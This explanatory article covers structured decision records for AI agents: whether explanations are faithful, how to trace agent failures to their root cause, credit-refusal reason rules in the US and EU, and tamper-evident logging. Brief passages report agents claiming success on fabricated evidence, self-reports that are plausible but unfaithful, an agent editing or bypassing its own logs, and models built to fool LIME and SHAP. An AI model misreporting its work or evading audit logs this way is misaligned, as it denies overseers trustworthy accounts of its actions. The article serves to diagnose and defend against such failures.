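# Machine-readable explanations of AI agents' decisions and their use in finding the causes of failures

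## What a decision record contains and what it is for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or sending a message, and chooses each next action based on the results so far. A decision record is a short, structured, machine-readable account of one decision, covering what the agent decided, on which inputs and evidence, and why. Developers and auditors want these records mainly for diagnosing failures, because an agent may take dozens of steps with nobody watching, and whoever repairs it has to find the step where it went wrong.

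Suppose an online shop uses an AI customer-service agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that his kettle has stopped working and asks for his $60 back. The agent refuses. A week later the customer complains, and an engineer has to find out why the agent refused.

She can start with the agent's stated reason, which is that the kettle arrived 45 days ago and the policy allows returns within 30 days. This is a self-report, the part of a decision record that the model writes about its reasons. She can also run software that varies the model's inputs and measures how much the output changes. This produces a feature attribution, a score computed from outside the model for how much each input contributed to an output. For example, the arrival date might score 0.7, the policy text 0.2 and the customer's message 0.1.

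She can also open the log, which shows that the agent checked the customer's identity, looked up an order, fetched the refund policy and wrote the refusal. The log also records the order number, from which she can see that the agent looked up the wrong order. The customer had bought two kettles. The broken one arrived 12 days ago, but the agent looked up the order for the other one. The self-report and the scores correctly identified the date as the reason for the refusal, but neither would have shown her that the date came from the wrong order.

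### The log, the harness and the record

The log is the agent's execution trace, which records what the agent observed, which tools it called with which arguments, and what the tools returned. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, for example to look up order 1182. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and writes the log. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) requires a harness to have four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness decides what the model sees and which tools it may call. It is therefore also the obvious place to record both.

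An engineer still has to compare the trace with the state of the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a refund task like the one above, Anthropic outlines checks that the system shows the correct refund status and that the agent called the tools for verifying identity, issuing the refund and sending a confirmation.

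Harnesses commonly log a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its answer or action, alongside the tool calls in the trace. The log proves that the model wrote this text, but as with any self-report, the text may not give the real cause of the action. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) warns that the text can diverge from the actual causes, especially when tool results or memory updates largely determine what the agent does next. It recommends linking each stated intention to the action that followed and to what the tool returned.

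Such a link, called an evidence link, points from a decision to the exact document, page, tool result or log entry that supports it. In the kettle case, a link from "45 days" to the result of the order lookup would have let a reader get from the false conclusion to the wrong order number in one click. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office work, describes harnesses that store each decision with the goal it serves, the constraints that applied and references to the evidence. In its example, an agent decides to recompute a growth rate in a business report, and the record shows which figures the agent compared and why it judged them comparable. When someone later revises a figure, the agent can reopen that decision.

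*Brain API* (2026) compares decision records with a plain log. It describes a control system that takes the top-ranked action among those that pass a policy, and lists six questions an auditor might ask afterwards. An auditor could answer all six from the system's decision records alone, but only two from the log of an ordinary admission checker, which receives one proposed action and accepts or rejects it. That log held nothing on the alternatives or on how to re-derive the choice. The perfect score is not very surprising, because the system's designers also wrote the questions. The choice can be re-derived because it follows a fixed rule. A language model's choice comes with no such rule to replay, so the reason for the choice is the hard part of its record to provide.

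### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that caused the decision. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

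In a variant of the refund case, there is only one kettle, it did arrive 45 days ago, and the customer's account has a note that he returned three other items this year. The agent refuses the refund and cites the 30-day limit. That reason is true of the order and fits the policy. But if the agent routinely refunds other customers at 45 days and refused this one because of the note, its stated reason is plausible without being faithful.

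Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The engineer therefore has to change an input and see whether the decision changes. She deletes only the note and runs the agent again. If it now pays, the note affected the decision. Then she restores the note and moves the arrival date to 12 days ago. If the agent still refuses, the time limit did not cause the refusal. Researchers use the same idea in a method called erasure. They remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and expect the decision to change, or remove the lowest-ranked ones and expect it to stay the same.

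An erasure test, which deletes part of the input and reruns the agent, can mislead. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and that removing a comma can change its answer. One rerun therefore proves little. The engineer would need to run each version many times and compare the refusal rates, ideally with an irrelevant deletion as a control. The deletion may also make the prompt odd enough that the model refuses for an unrelated reason. Erasure tests also tend to assume that inputs contribute independently, so they can miss a cause when two are present and either would be enough. If the agent refuses late requests and also refuses customers with the note, deleting the note from a late request changes nothing, even though the note alone would have led to a refusal.

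For these reasons, testers never observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary by task or model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and type of input, instead of whether it is faithful. It seems sensible to treat the truth of a decision record the same way.

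Self-reports may be especially unreliable. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer, and asking for an explanation can change the decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings may make explanations less faithful. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the fact that raters can tell whether an explanation convinces them but not whether it is true.

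Because models can cite constraints that did not affect their output, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that a stated reason should count as evidence only when something outside the model supports it, such as a check that ordinary code performed and logged. In the shop, the harness could compute the days since arrival and store the result. This would prove that the 30-day rule applied to the order, but it would prove that the rule caused the refusal only if the code, not the model, made the decision to refuse.

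### One decision and a run of many steps

Feature attribution developed around models that make a single prediction. Chaduvula and colleagues trained classifiers to sort job adverts into IT and non-IT posts and scored each word's influence. "Software" made the IT label more likely, and "accounting" made it less likely. For the simpler classifier, the ranking of words stayed fairly stable when they perturbed the adverts (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). When a model has one input and one output, identifying which words mattered is a reasonable way to explain its prediction.

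An agent's run is a sequence of states, actions and observations that succeeds or fails as a whole. The same researchers reduced runs on airline customer-service tasks to six yes-or-no features, such as whether the agent kept consistent track of the situation, and computed an attribution score for each feature. The scores ranked the features by their influence on predicted success across all the runs, but could not show where a given run had gone wrong.

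The example of the two kettles shows why. The refusal looks wrong, and an engineer who asks for an explanation of it gets the arrival date, which is a faithful answer. The agent applied the policy correctly to the order it had, but the error occurred two steps earlier, in the lookup.

This pattern is common in real runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. The agents used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now over a year old. The median failed run had 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message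 appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the project's history.

A decision record written at step 15 of that run could have been faithful in every field and still have rested on the false belief from step 2. Zhao and colleagues traced 30.7% of the decisive errors to false premises like this one, and the agent's later reasoning was consistent with them. The end of a run doesn't reliably expose the problem either, because in 26% of the failed runs the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence.

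### Finding the root cause

Root-cause analysis is the search for the earliest error or condition without which a failure would not have happened. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a definition for agents. A mistaken action in a failed run is decisive if replacing it with a correct one would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps following properly from the correction. The root cause is the earliest decisive mistake in the run.

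The earliest decisive mistake is not always the first step in the chain that led to the failure. *DeFA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing such chains, gives an example. One agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system produces the wrong count at step 19. Both the method and the human annotators placed the error at step 16. The table contributed to the failure but was not the mistake, and step 19 was what *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the final failure symptom.

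In practice, experts usually judge the "what if" by reading the log, without rerunning anything, and they find it hard. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the 184 failures in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled the doubtful ones by discussion. An accuracy score for diagnosis therefore measures agreement with careful human judgments, which could be wrong.

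Studies in this area often measure how long the diagnosis took, whether it was correct, and how good a repair it led to. Software operations teams have long tracked diagnosis time. *KRCA* (2026) reports that engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou took about 52 minutes on average to locate the cause of a failure by hand. The company's automated replacement correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of failure in 82% of 483 incidents.

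*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, the probability of naming the exact step responsible for a failure, from agent accuracy, the probability of naming the right agent in a team. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because one agent may act many times in a run. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) had two reviewers rate the repairs that people proposed, and separately asked those people how confident they felt.

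Confidence and correctness need to be kept separate because a plausible explanation can raise confidence without improving correctness. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer was wrong. A faster diagnosis is likewise an improvement only if it is correct. In the kettle case, an engineer who reads only the agent's reason could decide within a minute that the 30-day limit is too strict and have it changed, but the agent would go on looking up wrong orders. Agents also waste many steps on this kind of mistake. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 24% of failures ended with the agent repairing the wrong problem, and those repairs accounted for 39% of all the steps wasted after recovery had become impossible.

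A decision record therefore needs separate tests for whether it is true and whether it helps. The agent's reason for refusing the kettle refund was true but didn't help. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the reverse, an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning. To test whether a record is true, someone has to change the inputs it names and check whether the decision changes. Testing whether it helps means comparing how well people or programs diagnose the same failures with and without it.

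## Reasons for refused credit

Lenders had to explain automated decisions long before AI agents existed. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required them since the 1970s to tell refused applicants why. Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9) sets out the detailed rules and gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to send its decision. When lenders score applicants by computer, the scoring software usually selects the reasons too. It returns a few reason codes, each standing for a stock phrase such as "length of credit history", and the lender prints those phrases in its letter.

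A letter giving the reasons for refused credit is a very small decision record. It contains the decision and the inputs that counted most against the applicant, but no evidence links or execution trace. Regulators and courts have spent decades working out what counts as a main reason and how accurate it has to be, and anyone designing records for AI agents faces the same problems.

### The American rule

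Section 1002.9(b)(2), which BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action* reproduces, requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The lender may not simply cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one, even if its connection with credit risk is unclear. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the letter has to include "age of automobile". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so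 it can write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to guess that hers was too short. The commentary therefore requires faithful reasons, even if they seem implausible.

The rules also cover decisions made in stages, which are a little closer to an agent's situation. A lender may run a scorecard first and then have an employee review the file. The reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scorecard but the employee refuses her, the lender must give the factors the employee reviewed, even if the scorecard used the same ones. If her score falls between a clear pass and a clear fail and the employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

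The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender to disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score (or five, if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). According to the CFPB, passing on those factors does not satisfy Regulation B. They explain the score, but the lender may have refused the application for another reason.

The CFPB has applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using such algorithms still had to give applicants specific reasons, however complex the model. The law firm Krieg DeVault notes in its summary that these algorithms include artificial intelligence and machine learning. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the official sample form when it was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists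 both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

The withdrawal of the circulars affected enforcement but did not change the regulation they interpreted. The commentary, as it stood in August 2026, still required the actual reasons and contained no exception for models that are hard to explain. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the notice in which the agency describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but tells its staff not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Private litigants have more freedom, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn guidance in court.

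### Choosing the principal reasons

A scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. When an applicant scores below the pass mark, every factor on which she got less than full points contributed, so the lender needs a way to decide which ones were the principal reasons. The CFPB names two acceptable methods. The lender can report the factors on which she fell furthest below the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or those on which she fell furthest below the average among all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either.

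In this example, a lender uses a scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 200. One factor is credit utilization, the share of available credit that an applicant is already using. The applicant scores 140, so the lender refuses her credit. The table compares her points with the two averages named in the commentary and with the maximum available. All the figures are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap | Maximum | Gap |
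|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 85 | 25 | 100 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| Credit utilization | 20 | 50 | 30 | 52 | 32 | 60 | 40 |
| Account age | 35 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 50 | 15 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 30 | 5 | 32 | 7 | 40 | 15 |
| Total | 140 | 205 | 65 | 226 | 86 | 270 | 130 |

Her main reason for refusal is utilization when she is compared with applicants near the pass mark, and payment history when she is compared with all applicants. The commentary explicitly approves both methods, so two lenders with the same scorecard and the same applicant could lawfully send letters with different top reasons. Measuring from the maximum also puts payment history first. The commentary doesn't mention that method, so whether it complies depends on the meaning of "substantially similar", which the commentary doesn't define. The lender would have a reasonable defense here because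 the method ranks her factors in the same order as the all-applicant average does, but the two orders could differ for another applicant.

All the comparisons pick out the same two factors, so the choice of method would change only their order in a letter that lists both. But real scorecards can have many more than four factors, and the choice of method can then determine which ones the letter lists.

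The top reason is also a poor guide to what would have changed the decision. The applicant needs 60 more points to reach the pass mark of 200. Perfect utilization would add 40 and bring her to 180, so she would still be refused. Full points for payment history would bring her to exactly 200. If she raised both factors to the average for applicants near the pass mark, she would have 195 and would still fail. The letter includes none of this, and Regulation B doesn't require it to.

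### Shapley values

Subtraction works on a scorecard because each factor contributes its points regardless of the others. In many machine-learning models, the factors interact. A late payment might count for little by itself but heavily when the applicant is also close to her credit limit. To divide such a model's result among the factors, researchers borrowed a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint project among its participants.

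Here the participants are the model's features, meaning its inputs. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have this applicant's values and the rest take values from some reference group of people. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when the applicant's value for feature i joins the values already in S. The first bracket is a weight. If someone filled in the applicant's features one at a time in random order, it would be the probability that exactly the features in S came before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes, taken over all the orders in which the features could be filled in. The values for all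 the features add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference group's average.

On a scorecard, the Shapley formula reduces to subtraction. Filling in the applicant's utilization replaces the reference group's average points for utilization with her 20 points. Because the score is a sum, it changes by the same amount whichever features were filled in before. With applicants near the pass mark as the reference group, the change is always 20 − 50 = −30, and since the formula's weights add up to 1, the Shapley value is also −30. The values for the four features are −25, −30, −5 and −5, which sum to −65, her score of 140 minus the group's average of 205. The two methods in the commentary therefore give Shapley values with different reference groups. Measuring from the maximum also gives Shapley values, with one imaginary applicant who has full points as the reference.

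Points are harder to attribute when features interact. Suppose a model takes 60 points off an applicant who has both a recent late payment and high utilization, but none off an applicant who has only one of them. Our applicant has both, and the reference group has neither. If we fill in the late payment first, her score doesn't change, and filling in high utilization then lowers it by 60 points. In the other order, the late payment lowers it by 60. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, which is −30 for each feature.

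Nothing in the model corresponds to that equal split. Removing either feature would restore all 60 points, so one could reasonably attribute the whole loss to each. One could also attribute none of it to either, since neither feature alone would have lowered the score. Shapley's formula splits the loss equally because it follows sensible conventions for dividing a sum, including that the shares add up to the total and that features with identical roles get identical shares.

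The split also depends on who is in the reference group. Suppose half of that group has high utilization and still nobody has a late payment. Filling in the late payment first now lowers the score by 30 points on average, and filling it in second lowers it by 60, so its Shapley value is −45. Utilization gets −15. The late payment is now three times as important as utilization, although the applicant and the model are the same as before.

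### SHAP and LIME

Computing Shapley values exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Four features form 16 sets, but 30 form more than a billion. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that estimate the values. One version samples sets of features, fills in the missing ones from a background dataset, runs the model on the completed inputs and fits a weighted linear equation to its outputs. The equation's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

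LIME, introduced in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Each coefficient shows how much the output responds to a feature in the applicant's neighborhood, and whoever runs LIME has to choose how wide that neighborhood is.

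The two methods can disagree even about an ordinary scorecard. Suppose the scorecard gives 20 points for utilization to everyone who uses more than 80% of their available credit, and our applicant uses 95%. If LIME varies her utilization only between 90% and 100%, her points never change, so LIME gives utilization a score of zero. SHAP, with applicants near the pass mark as its background, gives it −30 and ranks it first. Both results are correct, because a small change in her utilization would make no difference, but she lost more points on utilization than on any other factor compared with those applicants. A lender that printed LIME's ranking might therefore leave out a factor that both of the CFPB's methods put in the top two.

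In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on tabular, text and image data. They found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most and in what order. The data scientists they questioned mostly settled such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favorite method. Methods that measure different things ought to differ, so this doesn't show that attributions are worthless. But a record with the entry "utilization: 0.4" is hard to interpret unless it also names the method and the reference group.

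The differences between versions of SHAP can matter legally. Some versions fill in the missing features at random from the background data, while others draw them only from people who resemble the applicant on the features already filled in. With the second method, a feature the model never uses can receive a share of the credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. A lender that copied the result into a letter could then cite a factor it had not scored, which the commentary forbids.

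Feature attributions can also be deliberately manipulated. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building classifiers that relied on a sensitive attribute, such as race, when the input looked real, and on a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless feature, so feature attributions can be as unfaithful as self-reports.

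### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the main right to reasons comes from data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in the SCHUFA case of 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. A scoring company can therefore have this duty even when its client sends the refusal.

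The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, sets out what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019. The Vienna court that later had to enforce the ruling noticed that the information CK had received showed her to have very good credit standing, which appeared to contradict the decision to refuse her.

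The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information CK needed. He asked for the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value that CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also asked for a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

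The CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The word "actually" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. The company had to explain any difference between the real profiling and the version it had described to her. It had to explain the system even if it was complex, and the explanation had to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard.

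The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats the suggestion. Such a counterfactual explanation avoids dividing responsibility for the result among the factors. Our scorecard applicant would learn that full points for payment history would have got her the loan, and that no improvement in utilization alone would have been enough. The lender's American letter would instead put utilization first if the lender compared her with applicants near the pass mark. Someone still has to decide which counterfactuals to mention, though, because she could also have passed with perfect utilization and 20 more points for payment history.

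Companies often resist these requests by claiming the scoring method is a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also found that the GDPR did not permit an Austrian provision that generally ruled out access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

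The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. Under Article 86, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a person can ask the deployer (the organization using the system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers nearly all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, as Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* notes. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so the GDPR will often take precedence for fully automated refusals.

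Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general application date. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, kept that date but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) both give December 2, 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. The postponed part includes the provisions of Article 6 that define which systems are high-risk. According to a Council of the EU document on how the delay, as originally proposed, would affect Article 86, Article 6 does not apply while its part of the Act is postponed. If so, no system yet counts as high-risk, and a refused applicant can't make practical use of Article 86 until December 2027.

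The amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. On this wording, a bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

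### Contesting a decision and finding a fault

The CJEU explicitly said that the GDPR right is meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A short list of reasons suits that purpose because the applicant knows things the lender doesn't. Suppose the credit bureau has mixed up our applicant's file with a namesake's, and the missed payments that took so many points off her score are his. The lender's software cannot detect the mistake. She reads "payment history", remembers that she has never missed a payment, and asks for her file. The reason accurately reflected a decision based on false data, and it still helped her find the error.

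This works only for faults that an individual can recognize. Suppose a software update wrongly takes 5 points off everyone's score for account age, and the lender measures gaps from the current average of all applicants. That average also falls by 5 points, so the gaps and the reasons in the letters stay the same. An applicant who should have passed with 203 now fails with 198. She receives an accurate list of her weakest factors, but none of them caused the mistake. Under the commentary, lenders may also use averages calculated when they developed the system. The gap for account age would then grow by 5 points, and the factor might start to appear in more letters. An analyst who counted reasons across thousands of refusals could take that as a warning, but each letter would still cite the applicant's accounts rather than the update.

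To find the fault, an engineer would need the date on which the applicant opened her oldest account, the points the software gave for it, and the version of the scorecard that was running. The AI Act's separate logging duties come closer to providing this, though the Omnibus postponed them for credit scoring to December 2027 too. The expert in Vienna had asked for much of what an engineer would want, including the formula, the value for each factor and a year of other people's scores for comparison. The Court was probably right that a formula alone would have done little to help CK dispute the refusal of a €10 phone contract, but someone repairing the scoring system would want the expert's list more than any explanation written for her.

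## Decision logs for AI agents

Most of the information the expert in Vienna wanted is easy to save when an agent makes a decision but hard to reconstruct later. The agent's harness can save it automatically because every input and tool call passes through the harness. The harness can't supply the reason for an action, so developers who want one require the model to write it down before it can act.

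Suppose the refund agent from the kettle case gives its decisions through a tool called decide_refund. The table shows a complete, invented record of the refusal.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | Run 5521, step 4 | Harness |
| Time | October 1, 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Harness |
| Model version | The exact dated version that answered | Harness |
| Agent version | Refund agent 3.2 (its instructions and tools) | Harness |
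| Tool called | decide_refund | Harness |
| Arguments | Order 1182, $60, "refuse" | Harness, copying the model's call |
| Documents read | R1: identity check. R2: lookup of order 1182. R3: refund policy, version 14 | Harness |
| Computed check | 45 days since delivery, limit 30 | Harness |
| Result | Refusal saved, message sent | Harness |
| Options considered | Refund in full, refuse | Model |
| Top evidence | R2 (delivered August 17), R3 (30-day limit) | Model |
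| Reason | "The kettle arrived 45 days ago and the policy allows returns within 30 days." | Model |
| Confidence | 0.95 | Model |

An engineer with this record could find the mistake quickly. The top evidence is R2, the lookup of order 1182, but the customer's account shows a second kettle on order 1240. The list of documents confirms that the agent never opened that order. The options field is a weaker clue. It doesn't include asking the customer which kettle he meant, so the model may not have noticed that there were two.

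She can trust the nine harness-written fields more than the model's four because ordinary code copied or computed each value as the agent ran. If she doubts one, she can read the code. The model's fields are self-reports, so the model can list an option it never considered or report 0.95 confidence in a guess.

Even a field written by the harness proves only what the code observed. The arguments prove that the model made a call to refuse a refund on order 1182, but 1182 could still be the wrong order. The list of documents proves that the policy was in the model's context, though the policy may not have affected the decision. The code can also log the wrong value, such as the name of the model it requested instead of the one that responded. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) gives the example of a request for "gpt-4o" that is handled by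 a specific dated version of the model.

A log needs more fields when a person approves the decision. TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which records what happened and when, from a decision trail, which also records the available evidence, the rule that applied, what the human reviewer saw and who was responsible for the decision. If an employee had approved the kettle refusal, the engineer would want to know whether the employee's screen showed one order or two.

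### Enforcing the record

Developers can enforce the record in five steps. They start with the tool's schema, the machine-readable description of the arguments the tool takes. The schema for decide_refund would require the options, evidence, reason and confidence as well as the order, amount and verdict. The model then supplies the reason as an argument, as it does the order number.

The model may leave out a field even when the schema requires it, so the harness checks each call before running the tool. If the reason is missing, the harness returns an error and the model tries again. Developers have to decide what happens after several failed attempts. The harness can block the action, which could leave a customer waiting because of a formatting problem, or it can let the action through and flag the record as incomplete. For a refund, handing the case to an employee is probably better than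 either.

Constrained output prevents most of these failures. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software that runs the model can set the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero. The model then can't finish a call without a reason field, although it can still reach its length limit before the call is complete. Constrained output guarantees the form of the record but not its content, so a text field for the reason can still contain "per policy" or a false reason.

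The harness next checks the evidence the model cites. Every document and tool result gets an identifier from the harness when it enters the model's context, such as R1 to R3 in the table. When the model cites an identifier, the harness checks that it was in the context at that step. It uses that step's context because harnesses often trim old material from long runs, and the model may cite something that has been removed. If the model also has to quote a passage, the harness can search for the exact words. With constrained output, the harness can allow only the current identifiers, plus "none" so that a model without evidence doesn't have to pick a document at random.

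This check catches invented citations but not irrelevant or mistaken ones. The kettle record passes because R2 was in the context and gives August 17 as the delivery date. Other software can check whether the stated reason, evidence and action agree, and the record would pass that check too.

Finally, the harness has to store the record where the agent can't edit it. An agent with access to the shop's files could otherwise change its own log, by accident or on purpose. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* describes a design in which a separate program signs each record with a cryptographic key that the agent doesn't hold. Each signature also covers the one before it:

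sₙ = Sign(key, recordₙ, sₙ₋₁)

If someone alters record 2, its signature no longer matches. Signing it again would change s₂ and break s₃ and every later signature, so the forger would need the key to rebuild the rest of the chain. Someone could still delete the last few records and leave a shorter chain that looks valid, unless an outside party holds a copy of the latest signature. The chain shows only that nobody changed the records after signing, not that they were true.

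These controls cover only the actions that pass through them. If the refund agent can also run commands on the shop's server, it might change the refund database directly and leave no record in decide_refund's log. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, makes a similar point about gateways, which sit between an agent and the models or tools it calls. A gateway records the traffic passing through it but misses planning and tool use inside the agent's own program.

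### A decision-log library

The open-source Rust library agent-decision-log mostly stores fields the model would write. According to Docs.rs' *Crate agent_decision_log*, each entry holds the options considered, the chosen option, the reason, free-form context and, later, the outcome. In the documentation's example, an agent can search the web or ask the user. It searches because the query is "specific enough to search without clarification", and the program later adds that the search found five relevant documents.

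The outcome field is a good idea because an engineer could compare reasons with outcomes over thousands of decisions and find, for example, that the agent often describes a query as specific enough just before a useless search.

But the library accepts whatever text the program passes to it, and the documentation describes no check on whether the reason is true or the evidence exists. The context in the example is only a turn number, so developers would have to add links to evidence themselves. Two sibling libraries cover the agent's calls and its cost and delay. The log is append-only within the program, but the library can save it as an ordinary text file that anyone with write permission can edit. The entry for the kettle refusal would contain two options, a choice and a reason, but no reference to order 1182 unless the developer had put one in the context field.

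### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how programs report their activity. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Spans nest inside each other to form a trace, so a refund run would appear as one span for the whole agent, with a span inside it for each model call and tool call. The project's semantic conventions give the fields standard names, which lets one company's software read another's logs. According to Greptime, a working group began developing conventions for generative AI in April 2024.

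OpenTelemetry's conventions cover the harness's part of the record well. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name and version, the model requested, the model that responded, the conversation and the number of tokens. For tool calls, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds the tool's name, an identifier for the call and the type of any error. When the agent searches a document collection, the span can also include the search text and each document's identifier and relevance score.

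By default, however, a log that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions omits the arguments and results of tool calls, the search text, the retrieved documents, the model's instructions and the messages. OpenTelemetry makes recording this content optional for sensible reasons, as it may be private and is often very large. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span.

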